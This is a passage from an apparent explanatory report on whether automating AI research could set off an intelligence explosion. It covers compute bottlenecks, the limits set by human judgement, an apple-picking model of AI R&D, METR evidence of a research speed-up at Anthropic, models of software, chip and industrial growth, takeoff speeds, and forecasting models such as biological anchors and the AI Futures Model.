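A hypothetical example shows how this unevenness limits the speed-up. Suppose a researcher splits the week equally between these two kinds of work, agents take over the share they succeed at, and failed attempts waste none of the researcher's time. The researcher still has to do 21% of the monitoring and 75% of the serving code, or 48% of the original hours, so the work gets done about twice as fast. If the agents became perfect at monitoring, the speed-up would rise only to about 2.7 times, because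 the serving code would still take 37.5% of the original hours.

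## What could stop the acceleration?

The speed of progress at one company can double without increasing further. Useful data may run short outside AI research, and some new algorithms may help only in larger training runs. AI research could also run short of chips for experiments, human judgement, or improvements that AI can find.

### Experiment compute

Researchers test many of their ideas by training models, which takes chips as well as people. Suppose a company's ten researchers have ten ideas a month, and it has enough chips to test ten. AI then gives the company the equivalent of 100 researchers, but no more chips. The company now has 100 ideas a month, but if every test takes the same amount of computing, it can still test only ten. Economists call inputs *complements* when more of one is of little use without more of the other.

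But the extra researchers could also discard weak ideas before testing them, or design tests that use a tenth of the computing power. Labour would then partly replace chips, making the two *substitutes*.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. Inputs are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. This table shows what happens to research effort when labour grows and computing power stays fixed, if the two have equal weight at the start:

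| σ | Effort with 10× the labour | Effort with 1,000× the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 32× |
| 2 | 4.3× | 266× |

With σ at 0.5, even unlimited labour could only double research effort.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out when progress would accelerate if AI could fully replace human researchers and the number of chips stayed fixed. If labour and compute are substitutes, progress accelerates when the return to research is above 1, as in Eth and Davidson's toy model. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is exactly 1, the return multiplied by labour's weight has to exceed 1, so with equal weights the return has to be above 2. If labour and compute are complements, progress can keep accelerating only if new ideas get easier to find as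 algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu think this is implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then have set off an intelligence explosion without AI.

The estimate of σ is based on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between researchers and computing power from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers during those years. A company that can easily replace researchers with computing power should respond by buying far more of it per researcher, and these companies did. The estimate was 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes, since it means that computing power per researcher rises about sixfold when researchers' pay doubles relative to the price of compute.

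Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of raw computing power, assuming that a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the company's biggest training runs. If computing power becomes ten times cheaper but the biggest runs use 1,000 times as much of it, each experiment costs 100 times as much. On this view, companies bought so many chips to keep up with the rising cost of experiments, as they would if labour couldn't replace experiments. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and implies that labour and experiments are nearly perfect complements.

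Neither estimate deserves much confidence. The data cover only 27 company-years, and Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. That assumption fixed the number of large experiments each company could run, and because the price of each experiment had risen sharply, the estimate based on large experiments was almost certain to be near zero. The estimate based on raw computing power is also fragile. When they calculated compute prices differently, it fell to 0.89, just inside the range for complements.

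OpenAI's budget shows how heavily AI research relies on experiments today. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024. Only 9.6% of this paid for the final training runs of released models, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). Most of the rest went to experiments, broadly defined to include generating synthetic data and training models that OpenAI never released. Final runs also took a minority of the research compute budget at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax (22.6%) and Z.ai (12.3%).

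OpenAI wouldn't have spent so much on experiments if it could easily have replaced them by hiring more people. But its budget is weak evidence of how well a far larger AI workforce could manage with the same chips. Denain and Wu point out that research chips tend to do less useful work than chips in final training runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and waits between experiments, so there is some waste to recover.

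Smaller experiments could help much more. If researchers can learn as much from a run a thousandth of the size, they can do 1,000 times as many with the same compute. Whitfill and Wu treat the ability to learn from smaller runs as fixed, but AI researchers might improve it. That possibility is the best reason to doubt that experiment compute will impose a hard limit. Small runs are less informative about algorithms whose benefits appear only at large scale.

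Companies could learn more about how much their progress depends on researchers and computing power without running an expensive trial. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### Human judgement

Even with unlimited chips, people could hold research back if AI automates most of the job but not all of it. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week and spends four of them deciding what to try and which results to trust. AI speeds up only the other 36 hours:

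| AI's speed-up of the other work | Time to do the original week's work | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 10× | 7.6 hours | 5.3× |
| 100× | 4.4 hours | 9.2× |
| Instant | 4 hours | 10× |

If humans must do four hours of a 40-hour task, the whole task can't go more than 10× faster, however fast AI does the rest. Raising the AI's speedup from 10× to 100× would less than double the overall speed. Halving the human part to two hours would raise the limit to 20×. Computer scientists call this kind of limit Amdahl's law.

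The ceiling can rise as AI takes over more of the judgement. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI progress as both increasing the research that the same chips can do and shrinking the share of tasks that only people can do. In the example above, if each doubling of AI technology halved the human share, it would also double the ceiling. The need for human judgement could then slow the acceleration without ending it.

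It is hard to tell how fast that share is shrinking. In Anthropic's test of research decisions, Mythos Preview beat researchers 64% of the time when the researchers had taken a detour, but models beat them only about 20% of the time when they had chosen well. Nobody knows in advance which kind of decision they are making. If we combine the two results and ignore ties, a model would match researchers overall only if about two-thirds of their decisions were detours. Companies would therefore do better to use these models for second opinions than to let them decide.

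The test also covered fairly small decisions, such as how to find out why a training run keeps crashing. Deciding what a team should study for the next year is a different skill, and the evidence on AI's ability to do it is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study in which experts rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones, though a highly rated idea can still fail when someone tries it. They also cite a study that found weaknesses in both AI's taste and its execution.

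Anthropic has two replies to the concern about taste. The first is that even if Claude never develops good judgement, each researcher can direct far more work than before. This is true, but as the table shows, the benefit levels off as the human part makes up more of the job. The second is that AI systems may learn research taste as they learned to explain why a joke is funny, after failing at it for a while. This could end the bottleneck. The improvement between models on detours is some evidence for it, though examples of jokes are much easier to find than examples of good research programmes.

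Companies can also use AI to relieve the bottlenecks it creates. When people couldn't review code as fast as Claude wrote it, Anthropic had another copy of Claude check every proposed change. A retrospective analysis found that these checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, which is useful but leaves most of the bugs to be found some other way.

### Running out of improvements AI can find

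The usual models of self-improvement treat AI as extra researchers, or as a tool that makes people faster. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, consider AI agents that can find only some kinds of improvement. They compare an agent to a robot that picks apples faster than a person but can't reach the top of the tree, while the person can reach every apple.

Suppose the tree has 100 apples and the robot can reach 40 of them. In each round, the robot picks half of the apples left within its reach, while a person working alone on an identical tree picks 10% of all those left:

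| Rounds | Apples picked by the robot | Apples picked by the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 30 | 19 |
| 3 | 35 | 27 |
| 5 | 39 | 41 |
| 10 | 40 | 65 |

The robot is ahead until the fifth round and then has almost nothing left to do. A second robot of the same height wouldn't help much. Similarly, even if one agent is worth a week of a researcher's time, two agents may not be worth two weeks.

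On this view, each new generation of AI gives research a one-time jump. AI agents quickly make the improvements they can find, and then progress returns to the human pace until a better model arrives. Overall progress might still look smooth, because companies release models often and human discoveries create new easy improvements for agents to find.

Cunningham and Shetty found some support for this in early 2026. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to code that trains a small language model. About 20 helped, and together they cut training time by about 11%. Karpathy considered the gains real but not groundbreaking. In a public contest to train a model to GPT-2's level as fast as possible, two AI contributions cut training time by about 1.2% and 0.9%. Muon, a training method that people invented for the contest, had cut it by 21%, and several developers of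 large models later adopted it.

The comparison with Muon is somewhat unfair, because Muon came early in the contest, when there was more time left to save. The evidence also predates most of this year's progress. Cunningham and Shetty quoted the mathematician Terence Tao, who said AI was good at "knocking off the easiest of the problems". Later in 2026, AI solved a much harder one, a Millennium Prize problem. The apple-picking model allows for this, since it treats better AI models as taller robots, but the result shows how quickly AI can move on to harder problems.

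In this model, the robot eating apples and growing represents recursive self-improvement. Progress sustains itself only if enough apples hang just above the robot's current reach, so that each increase in height lets it reach enough food for a larger one. A gap in the middle of the tree could stop the process even if there were plenty of apples higher up. In AI research, such a gap would mean a shortage of improvements slightly too hard for current agents. People could still make the harder discoveries, but progress would again depend on human researchers.

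Some parts of AI development may also offer more easy improvements than others. Cunningham and Shetty suspect that pretraining offers relatively few, because learning whether a change works at scale takes a lot of time and money. Agents can test prompts and tools for a finished model much more cheaply.

This unevenness could cause the "growth spurts" that Cunningham and colleagues expect. In the earlier example of two 50-unit training stages, AI can improve only one. At first, a 1% reduction in that stage cuts the total by 0.5%. After AI has halved the stage three times, the stage uses only 6.25 of the remaining 56.25 units, and another 1% reduction cuts the total by just 0.11%. AI could therefore keep improving that stage at the same rate while overall progress almost stopped.

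Each generation of agents can produce only a limited spurt of progress, but that spurt may not be the last. The next model might be able to improve the other stage, or AI that is good only at narrow optimisation might discover something broadly useful. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that lets models learn efficiently after release, which could turn progress on narrow tasks into much broader progress.

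### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviewers asked whether AI would automate AI research, what might hinder this, what evidence would change their minds, and what companies and governments should do about the risks.

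Only two interviewees clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but in 16 of the interviews, people doubted on technical grounds that growth would be explosive. Many of them evidently expect AI to help build better AI without causing explosive growth.

Interviewees raised compute as a possible constraint in 11 interviews and data in five. Some of those who mentioned compute saw it as an engineering problem that companies could solve rather than a hard limit. Fifteen people distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce plenty of both.

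Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Either group could be biased by its surroundings. Company researchers have watched the progress from inside, but their employers have to impress investors. One professor said that in academia, "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough."

The interviews are useful for learning people's reasons, but not for estimating how common each view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found some of them through personal contacts, and looked for a range of opinions. The interviews also took place before the acceleration that METR measured.

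Forecasters were cautious at that time too. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR pilot study from August 2025 in which participants estimated the chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. Those estimates look low now that Anthropic's rate of progress has roughly doubled, although a doubling at one company is still well short of a tripling across the field.

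### What the METR evidence changes

In November 2026, Davidson considered what METR's assessment implies for each link in the feedback loop. More capable models provide more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and that effort produces more capable models.

Davidson's largest update was about how much research labour a gain in capability produces. Research labour at Anthropic, adjusted for quality, seems to have grown a great deal while capability scores rose by only about two years' worth of progress at the old rate. Davidson had expected such a large increase in labour to require much more capable models.

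**From labour to total effort.** The pace of progress roughly doubled, probably mostly because of AI, while training compute grew no faster than before. This is evidence against the most extreme view of compute bottlenecks, in which extra labour barely helps unless computing power also grows faster. It doesn't test a more moderate view, which Davidson finds plausible, in which a shortage of compute eventually caps progress at several times today's pace.

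Suppose that labour and compute are complements, with σ at 0.5, but compute starts with a weight of only 20%. Ten times the labour then raises research effort 3.6-fold, slightly more than the 3.2-fold increase when σ is 1 and the weights are equal. The two cases look almost the same at today's uplift, so we can't use data from early in the acceleration to work out which one we are in. With 1,000 times the labour, research effort rises about fivefold in the first case, which is its ceiling, and 32-fold in the second.

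Experiment compute may also have grown faster than before, even though training compute didn't. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more computing power. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this formula, doubling progress would take 3.5 times as much labour if compute stayed fixed, but only twice as much if compute also doubled. Tadepalli estimates that accounting for compute growth brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%, compared with METR's guess of about 80%. If that is right, the doubling is weaker evidence that more labour can speed up progress without more compute.

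Mowshowitz emphasises, with alarm, that METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Davidson gives this only a little weight, since METR wasn't confident about it and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks. The evidence also doesn't show how much algorithmic progress would slow if training runs stopped growing.

**From total effort to capability.** Factors other than AI labour probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, and one may be that progress had become easier. In that case, a given amount of research effort produces more improvement than Davidson had thought. His estimate needs only a small update if AI labour caused most of the acceleration, and a larger one if it didn't. Anyone who doubts that AI was responsible has to explain the faster progress another way, such as by higher returns to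 research or faster growth in hiring and experiment compute.

Overall, Davidson thinks an intelligence explosion has become more likely but that it "could still go either way".

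## How fast would the change be once research is automated?

If AI research begins to accelerate itself, software, chips and the wider economy would speed up at very different rates. An AI company can start using a better algorithm on its existing chips almost immediately. A better chip design often takes years to reach production. Faster economic growth requires new factories, power stations and machines, and permission to build them. AI software could therefore improve enormously in a year when most businesses notice little change.

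### Software

Davidson and Houlden estimated how fast software would improve in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their model begins when AI takes over all the research at one company. The company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold. The model assumes that the number of chips stays fixed and that nobody pauses the work for safety checks or legal review. The outcome depends mainly on three inputs.

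The first is the initial speed-up. In a simple formula, research goes about 15 times faster, with a factor of 2.8 from the extra copies and 5.5 from faster thinking. The speed-up is well below 900 because researchers duplicate each other's work and have to wait for experiments. Five researchers in a survey gave answers that imply a factor of 10 when asked about the total, and 28 when asked about each source separately. Davidson and Houlden chose lower estimates, with a median of 8 and a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found the easiest improvements.

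After that jump, progress speeds up or slows down depending on the return to research. Davidson and Houlden start with the computer vision estimate of 1.4, raise it to about 4, and then lower it to 1.2, for much the same reasons as Eth and Davidson. They also lower it to account for good ideas having become scarcer by then. Their range of 0.4 to 3.6 implies about a 60% chance that progress accelerates at first. Because the adjustments are so large, the estimate depends at least as much on their judgement as on the vision data.

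The last input is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10^28 operations, while a human brain performs about 10^24 in a lifetime of learning. Matching the brain's learning efficiency would be a 10,000-fold gain, or four orders of magnitude. Software might go well beyond that, since people don't live long enough to make full use of their synapses and can't copy their knowledge into another brain. Allowing for uncertainty, they estimate 6 to 16 orders of magnitude in total. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this is room for 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate.

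The model calculates how long each doubling of software takes from the one before:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here r is the return to research, and p, about 0.3, measures how much extra labour speeds up the work. When r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last. But r falls with every doubling and reaches zero at the limit, so even if progress accelerates at first, it eventually slows.

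Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with different values. They found about a 60% chance that AI makes at least three years of progress within one year, and about a 20% chance that it makes at least ten. The chances of making the same amounts of progress within four months were about 40% and 10%. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

These are years of *overall* progress, about half of which has come from software and half from computing power. If only software progress speeds up eightfold, the result is therefore about four years of overall progress per year.

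To see which input matters most, we can put the extreme values into the equations one at a time and keep the others at their medians. The table shows roughly how many years of progress AI would make in the first year:

| Input | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up (2 to 32 times) | 1 | 6.5 |
| Return to research (0.4 to 3.6) | 1 | 11 |
| Distance to the limits (6 to 16 orders of magnitude) | 3 | 5 |

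The return to research makes the biggest difference over one year. The distance to software's limits matters little at first, but it caps total progress. If software has room for only 11 years of progress, AI can't go beyond that without better chips or more of them. Davidson and Houlden say they are especially uncertain about this distance, which they estimated partly by guesswork.

They also concede that the model is a back-of-the-envelope calculation and that they don't put much faith in the specific numbers. The model doesn't describe how AI would make the improvements, and it leaves out the possibility of a new paradigm. It assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and computing power, so progress would be slower if experiments were harder to replace. On the other hand, companies would probably keep buying chips, which would make progress faster than in the model.

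The sudden start is unrealistic too, since Anthropic's progress had already roughly doubled by October 2026 with people still doing much of the work. When Davidson and Houlden had AI's help grow gradually over five years instead, the chance of three years of progress in one year stayed at about 60%, and the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to about 30%. They suspect the increase came from the more favourable inputs they used in that version.

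*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a similarly fast case, using returns of 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If returns stayed that high after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would become ten times faster than today within about 18 months. In Davidson and Houlden's model, returns begin falling immediately, so a tenfold speedup is harder to reach.

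Training time is another obstacle. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more. If every new model took three months, a company could make only four generations a year, and each would have to bring a year's worth of progress for the company to make four years of progress in one.

A company could avoid some of the delay by using part of its efficiency gains to shorten training, or by improving the same model repeatedly after pretraining. When Davidson and Houlden accounted for shorter training, their results hardly changed. But they assumed that training could always get faster as research did, and that assumption is in doubt.

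### Narrow and broad capabilities

"Three years of progress" could mean three years of progress in mathematics and coding but much less in running a hospital. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the *narrow* capabilities that help AI improve algorithms from the *broad* ones that matter for the rest of the economy. Only the narrow capabilities have to improve for the research loop to continue.

Suppose that AI makes training algorithms twice as efficient three times, and each doubling comes faster than the last. Each one also adds less to AI's ability at messy work, because developers lack good data on that work. With invented numbers:

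| Doubling of efficiency | Time taken | Gain in broad ability | Gain per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 points | 1 |
| Second | 8 months | 6 points | 0.75 |
| Third | 6 months | 3 points | 0.5 |

Algorithmic progress doubles in speed, while progress on messy work slows by half. Broad capabilities also accelerate only if algorithmic progress speeds up enough to outweigh the decline in how much each improvement helps with other work.

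Cunningham and colleagues find this kind of split plausible because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems. Naam's comparison of benchmark scores with work inside OpenAI and Google suggests that AI can have much more of one kind of ability than the other. Chan and colleagues also expect data to limit progress more in fields such as biology than in AI research.

The division is blurry. Cunningham and colleagues point out that narrow progress would probably include much of mathematics and software engineering, so it would affect the economy, though very unevenly. Progress could also spread to other work if automated researchers found a way for models to learn efficiently on the job, as Patel expects.

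Slow progress at messy work might not delay AI's dangers. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, compares the economy to a chain in which the weakest links limit output. AI has to automate the vast majority of those links before growth speeds up much, but breaking just one can do great harm. An AI that is superhuman only at software engineering could help a criminal hack the financial system years before AI makes most people richer.

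### Better chips and more of them

AI could also increase its own computing power, by designing better chips or helping to make more of them. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff in which AIs do all the work of improving computers. If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the second takes one year, because the AIs now think twice as fast. The third takes six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, at which point the model implies infinite computing power.

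Even if AI automated chip design, manufacturers would still need time to build and test each new generation. Each doubling of chip performance has also needed more researchers and more money than the last. Existing shortages of chips and power would slow the start further.

In *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill roughly estimate the chance of sustained acceleration at 50% for the software loop, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. They call this a rough research note and aren't very confident in the conclusions.

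Chip production is the slowest of these loops, even though they consider it the most likely to sustain acceleration. Better software needs new ideas, which get harder to find. A company can make more chips by building another copy of a working factory, but that takes years.

### Robots that build robots

The same reasoning applies to industry as a whole. Today, a new factory is of little use without people to staff it. If AI could do physical work through robots, the robots could build more robots and the factories, mines and power stations they need. Each addition would increase how much the economy could build next.

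Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast an automated economy could grow. The estimate uses official American tables of what 402 industries bought from each other in 2017, such as the electricity, ore and machining that go into aluminium. Binder adds the cost of robots and chips to replace the workers, then calculates how fast the whole system could copy itself. It could grow much faster than today's economy because people now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment replaces worn-out equipment.

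Fast growth doesn't require very cheap robots. A $30,000 robot that replaces labour costing $30 an hour pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks of running day and night. Even if robots and chips cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, the growth rate wouldn't change much, because they make up only a small part of the economy's output.

| Binder's case | Time for physical output to double |
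|---|---|
| Fully automated industry, growing at its maximum rate | about 1 year |
| The same, with construction delays | well under 2 years |
| Half of output reinvested and half consumed | 20 months |
| No fossil fuels, at today's production costs | nearly 2 years |

These figures apply to an economy that is already automated. Binder expects that if AGI arrived today, total production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Until then, investors would compete for scarce machinery and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods would rise.

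The calculation is useful because it doesn't require any new science. Its main weakness is that it assumes AI can control robots well enough to do nearly all industrial work. Binder argues that the hardware has been adequate for decades, since people have long used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material and build structures under water. This shows that machines can do skilled work under human control, but it is weaker evidence that AI able to do office work could soon control them as well, though robots can already fold laundry and assemble boxes.

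Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that robot production currently doubles about every three years and can't grow much faster until new factories open. Most parts are easy enough to get, but a shortage of high-precision reducers, a type of gearing, limits output to about 500,000 humanoid robots a year, which is still 30 times current production. Binder expects tens of millions of robots within a few years, so manufacturers would have to expand their supply of reducers many times over or find designs that don't use them.

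Raw materials look like a smaller problem. Mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its costs wouldn't slow growth much. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and climate damage would limit the use of coal and gas. An economy that switched to solar, batteries and nuclear power could still double in about two years.

It is harder to predict whether people and governments would allow the expansion. Binder thinks regulation would slow it but probably couldn't stop it, because a state or country that refused would see its rivals grow rich. This is a good reason to doubt that a ban would last forever, but in the first few years residents could still block power stations and regulators could keep robots off building sites. Software could still change a great deal during such delays.

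### When the loops reinforce each other

Progress in software, chips or industry would also speed up progress in the other two. Better AI raises output, and some of the extra output pays for computing power and data that improve AI further, as already happens inside AI companies.

This makes self-sustaining acceleration easier to reach. With the economic loops included, the acceleration condition of Cunningham and colleagues roughly becomes:

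**research loop + economic loops > 1**

On their mid-2026 figures, the research loop had a strength of a little under 0.6, so the economic loops would have needed to supply a little over 0.4. Nobody has good estimates of the economic loops' strength, because there is little direct evidence of how much improvements in AI raise GDP. These loops also take longer to work, since someone has to earn or raise the money and then build something with it.

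In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) work out the conditions for explosive growth, which they define as growth whose rate keeps rising. Research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

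In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other sectors leads to infinite output within six years. In this analysis, tasks that AI can't yet do don't prevent infinite output, provided automation spreads to them fast enough.

As in the simpler models of AI research, the infinity isn't a literal forecast. The more useful result is that the rest of the economy can start to strengthen the loop before it is mostly automated. But the "fast enough" condition is important, and we can't use a simulation to determine whether hospitals, builders and governments would meet it.

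Forecasts of economic growth differ mainly because people disagree about that condition. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, reports that the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.1 percentage points to annual growth over the next few years. The investment company ARK Invest considers 7% growth plausible, which would double the economy every decade. Epoch AI has suggested that growth could exceed 20% a year under certain conditions, which would double the economy in less than four years.

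Binder objects that low estimates of this kind essentially assume AI's abilities will stay at their 2023 level. That is a fair objection to using them for the 2030s, but they may still be right about the next few years, since most companies have so far seen little effect on productivity.

### Continuous change can still be fast

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. People often ask whether it will be slow or fast, which mixes up two questions: whether progress comes in a sudden jump, and how long the whole change takes.

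In a 2018 essay, Paul Christiano made the best-known case against a sudden jump. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the world, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that already has large effects. Many companies are trying to make the most useful system they can, so they are unlikely to overlook an easy improvement that would put one of them far ahead. The usual counterexample is humans, who took over the world after fairly small changes to an ape's brain. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting for skill with technology, whereas AI developers are aiming directly at useful abilities.

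Christiano calls a takeoff "slow" if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. So a slow takeoff could still overwhelm governments, though they would at least have warning.

The evidence since 2018 mostly supports Christiano. Language models became useful to hundreds of millions of people well before they could automate research, and Anthropic's speed-up began while people still ran the research. Larger steps could still come later, because if research gets faster while training time stays fixed, each new model will improve more on the last. The public might also see a jump where the company saw steady progress, if the company kept its intermediate models private.

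Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI's effects will arrive slowly because people and institutions have to change before they can use it well. Factories gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after owners had rearranged their factories and retrained their workers. On this view, a sudden leap in AI's abilities needn't cause a sudden change in the economy.

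AI progress could therefore be continuous but very fast, as Christiano's test allows, or come in jumps that take decades to affect most people.

Binder replies that slow adoption only delays an industrial explosion, and that AI workers would spread faster than earlier machines because using one would be more like hiring a skilled employee. The comparison with hiring is convincing for work that a company can hand over entirely, such as translating a manual, but less so for medicine or construction, where someone has to be legally responsible for the result and a new method may need years of trials. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument still gives little reason to expect AI research itself to be slow, because an AI company can adopt its own tools without waiting for anyone else.

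*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) gives another reason to expect adoption to speed up. It estimates that better hardware and more efficient software will cut the computing cost of a fixed job at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold annual reduction, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. Even if the best models stopped improving, many more people could afford what those models can already do. But cheaper AI won't shorten a clinical trial or a planning dispute nearly as much.

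Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system more capable than large organisations of people. They describe four ways to get there from AGI: scaling it up, finding new paradigms, combining many agents, and recursive improvement. Several of these could happen at once, so ASI might arrive even if recursive improvement proved weak. They expect limits to slow progress eventually, but think nobody knows when. Until then, they suggest, AI might lead to breakthroughs in one field after another, causing a series of transformations rather than a single abrupt change when AGI arrives.

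## How do these assumptions move the forecast dates?

When AI speeds up research, it brings every later milestone closer, including full automation of the research itself. Forecasters therefore have to decide how much AI will help before it can do all of the research. Their assumptions differ widely, and their median dates (by which they see a 50% chance) have ranged from 2027 to the 2050s for broadly similar milestones.

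### Comparing computers with brains

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 *biological anchors* report estimated how fast effective compute was growing and how much of it transformative AI would need. Nobody could measure that requirement, so Cotra averaged several guesses from biology, giving more weight to the likelier ones. The guesses included the computation needed to train a human brain and all the computation in animal brains over the history of evolution. The resulting median forecast for transformative AI was around 2050.

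Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces most of the error in Cotra's forecast to her assumption that algorithmic efficiency would improve by about 30% a year. It roughly tripled each year instead. She had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, and had said openly that she had researched this part of the forecast least. Because of this and smaller errors, she expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

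Suppose that transformative AI needed 12 orders of magnitude more effective compute than existed in 2020. The wait would be

12 / log₁₀ 3.6 ≈ 21.6 years at the expected rate

12 / log₁₀ 10.7 ≈ 11.7 years at the actual rate

so the date would move from about 2042 to 2032.

Cotra's model also left out AI's help with research, which Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model added. Davidson divided research on software and chips into many tasks and assumed AI would take them over gradually. The most important new input was how much more effective compute AI needs to do all the tasks than to do 20% of them. In the model, each task AI took over increased research effort, which led to better AI that took over more tasks. New ideas also became harder to find as research progressed.

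Adding self-improvement moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives 2050 and 2040 for the same two forecasts, also a ten-year difference. John Crox later put the growth rates measured since 2020 into Davidson's model, and the date moved to 2030. Correcting the inputs moved the date by 13 years, slightly more than adding self-improvement did.

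Both models still depended on a comparison with the brain, and neither used measurements of what AI could do.

### The AI Futures Model, stage by stage

In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described a scenario in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, by the pseudonymous writer titotal, criticised both forecasting methods behind the scenario, and Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, agreed to make several changes.

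The group, now called the AI Futures Project, released a new model in December 2025. It has three stages.

The first milestone is an Automated Coder, an AI good enough that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The model extends METR's time-horizon trend until it reaches the length the forecaster thinks an Automated Coder needs. It then moves the date later to account for slower growth in chips and staff, and earlier to account for AI's help with research.

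The forecast dates depend heavily on whether doubling times stay constant or shrink. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which the trend never reaches if doublings always take the same time. The forecasters therefore usually assume that each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less than the one before, the whole infinite series takes 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months. When Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, switched to constant doubling times and kept everything else the same, the forecast date for the Automated Coder became five years later, 2034.

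**Automating research taste.** Besides coding, a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) has to choose directions, select experiments and learn from the results as well as the best human researcher. How long AI takes to develop this research taste depends on how good its taste already is when coding is automated, how fast it improves, and how much automated coding speeds up research when experiments still need chips.

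After the SAR, the model covers AI's progress through Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) to superintelligence, defined as twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional. Progress can accelerate through better taste alone if taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. With Lifland's settings, that happened in 38% of simulations. In the median case, each doubling of AI's contribution would take 20% longer than the last if only taste improved, although extra chips could still keep progress moving.

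The new model put automated coding much later than the models behind *AI 2027*. With Lifland's median settings, the date for a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone, moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The AI Futures Project divides the delay roughly as follows:

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI helps less before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
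| Research needs experiment compute as well as labour | 1 year |
| New estimates, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |

The first change corrected the old model's assumption that if AI doubled the speed of research, efficiency would keep growing twice as fast forever, even though ideas get harder to find. A bug had also exaggerated the help from early AI systems.

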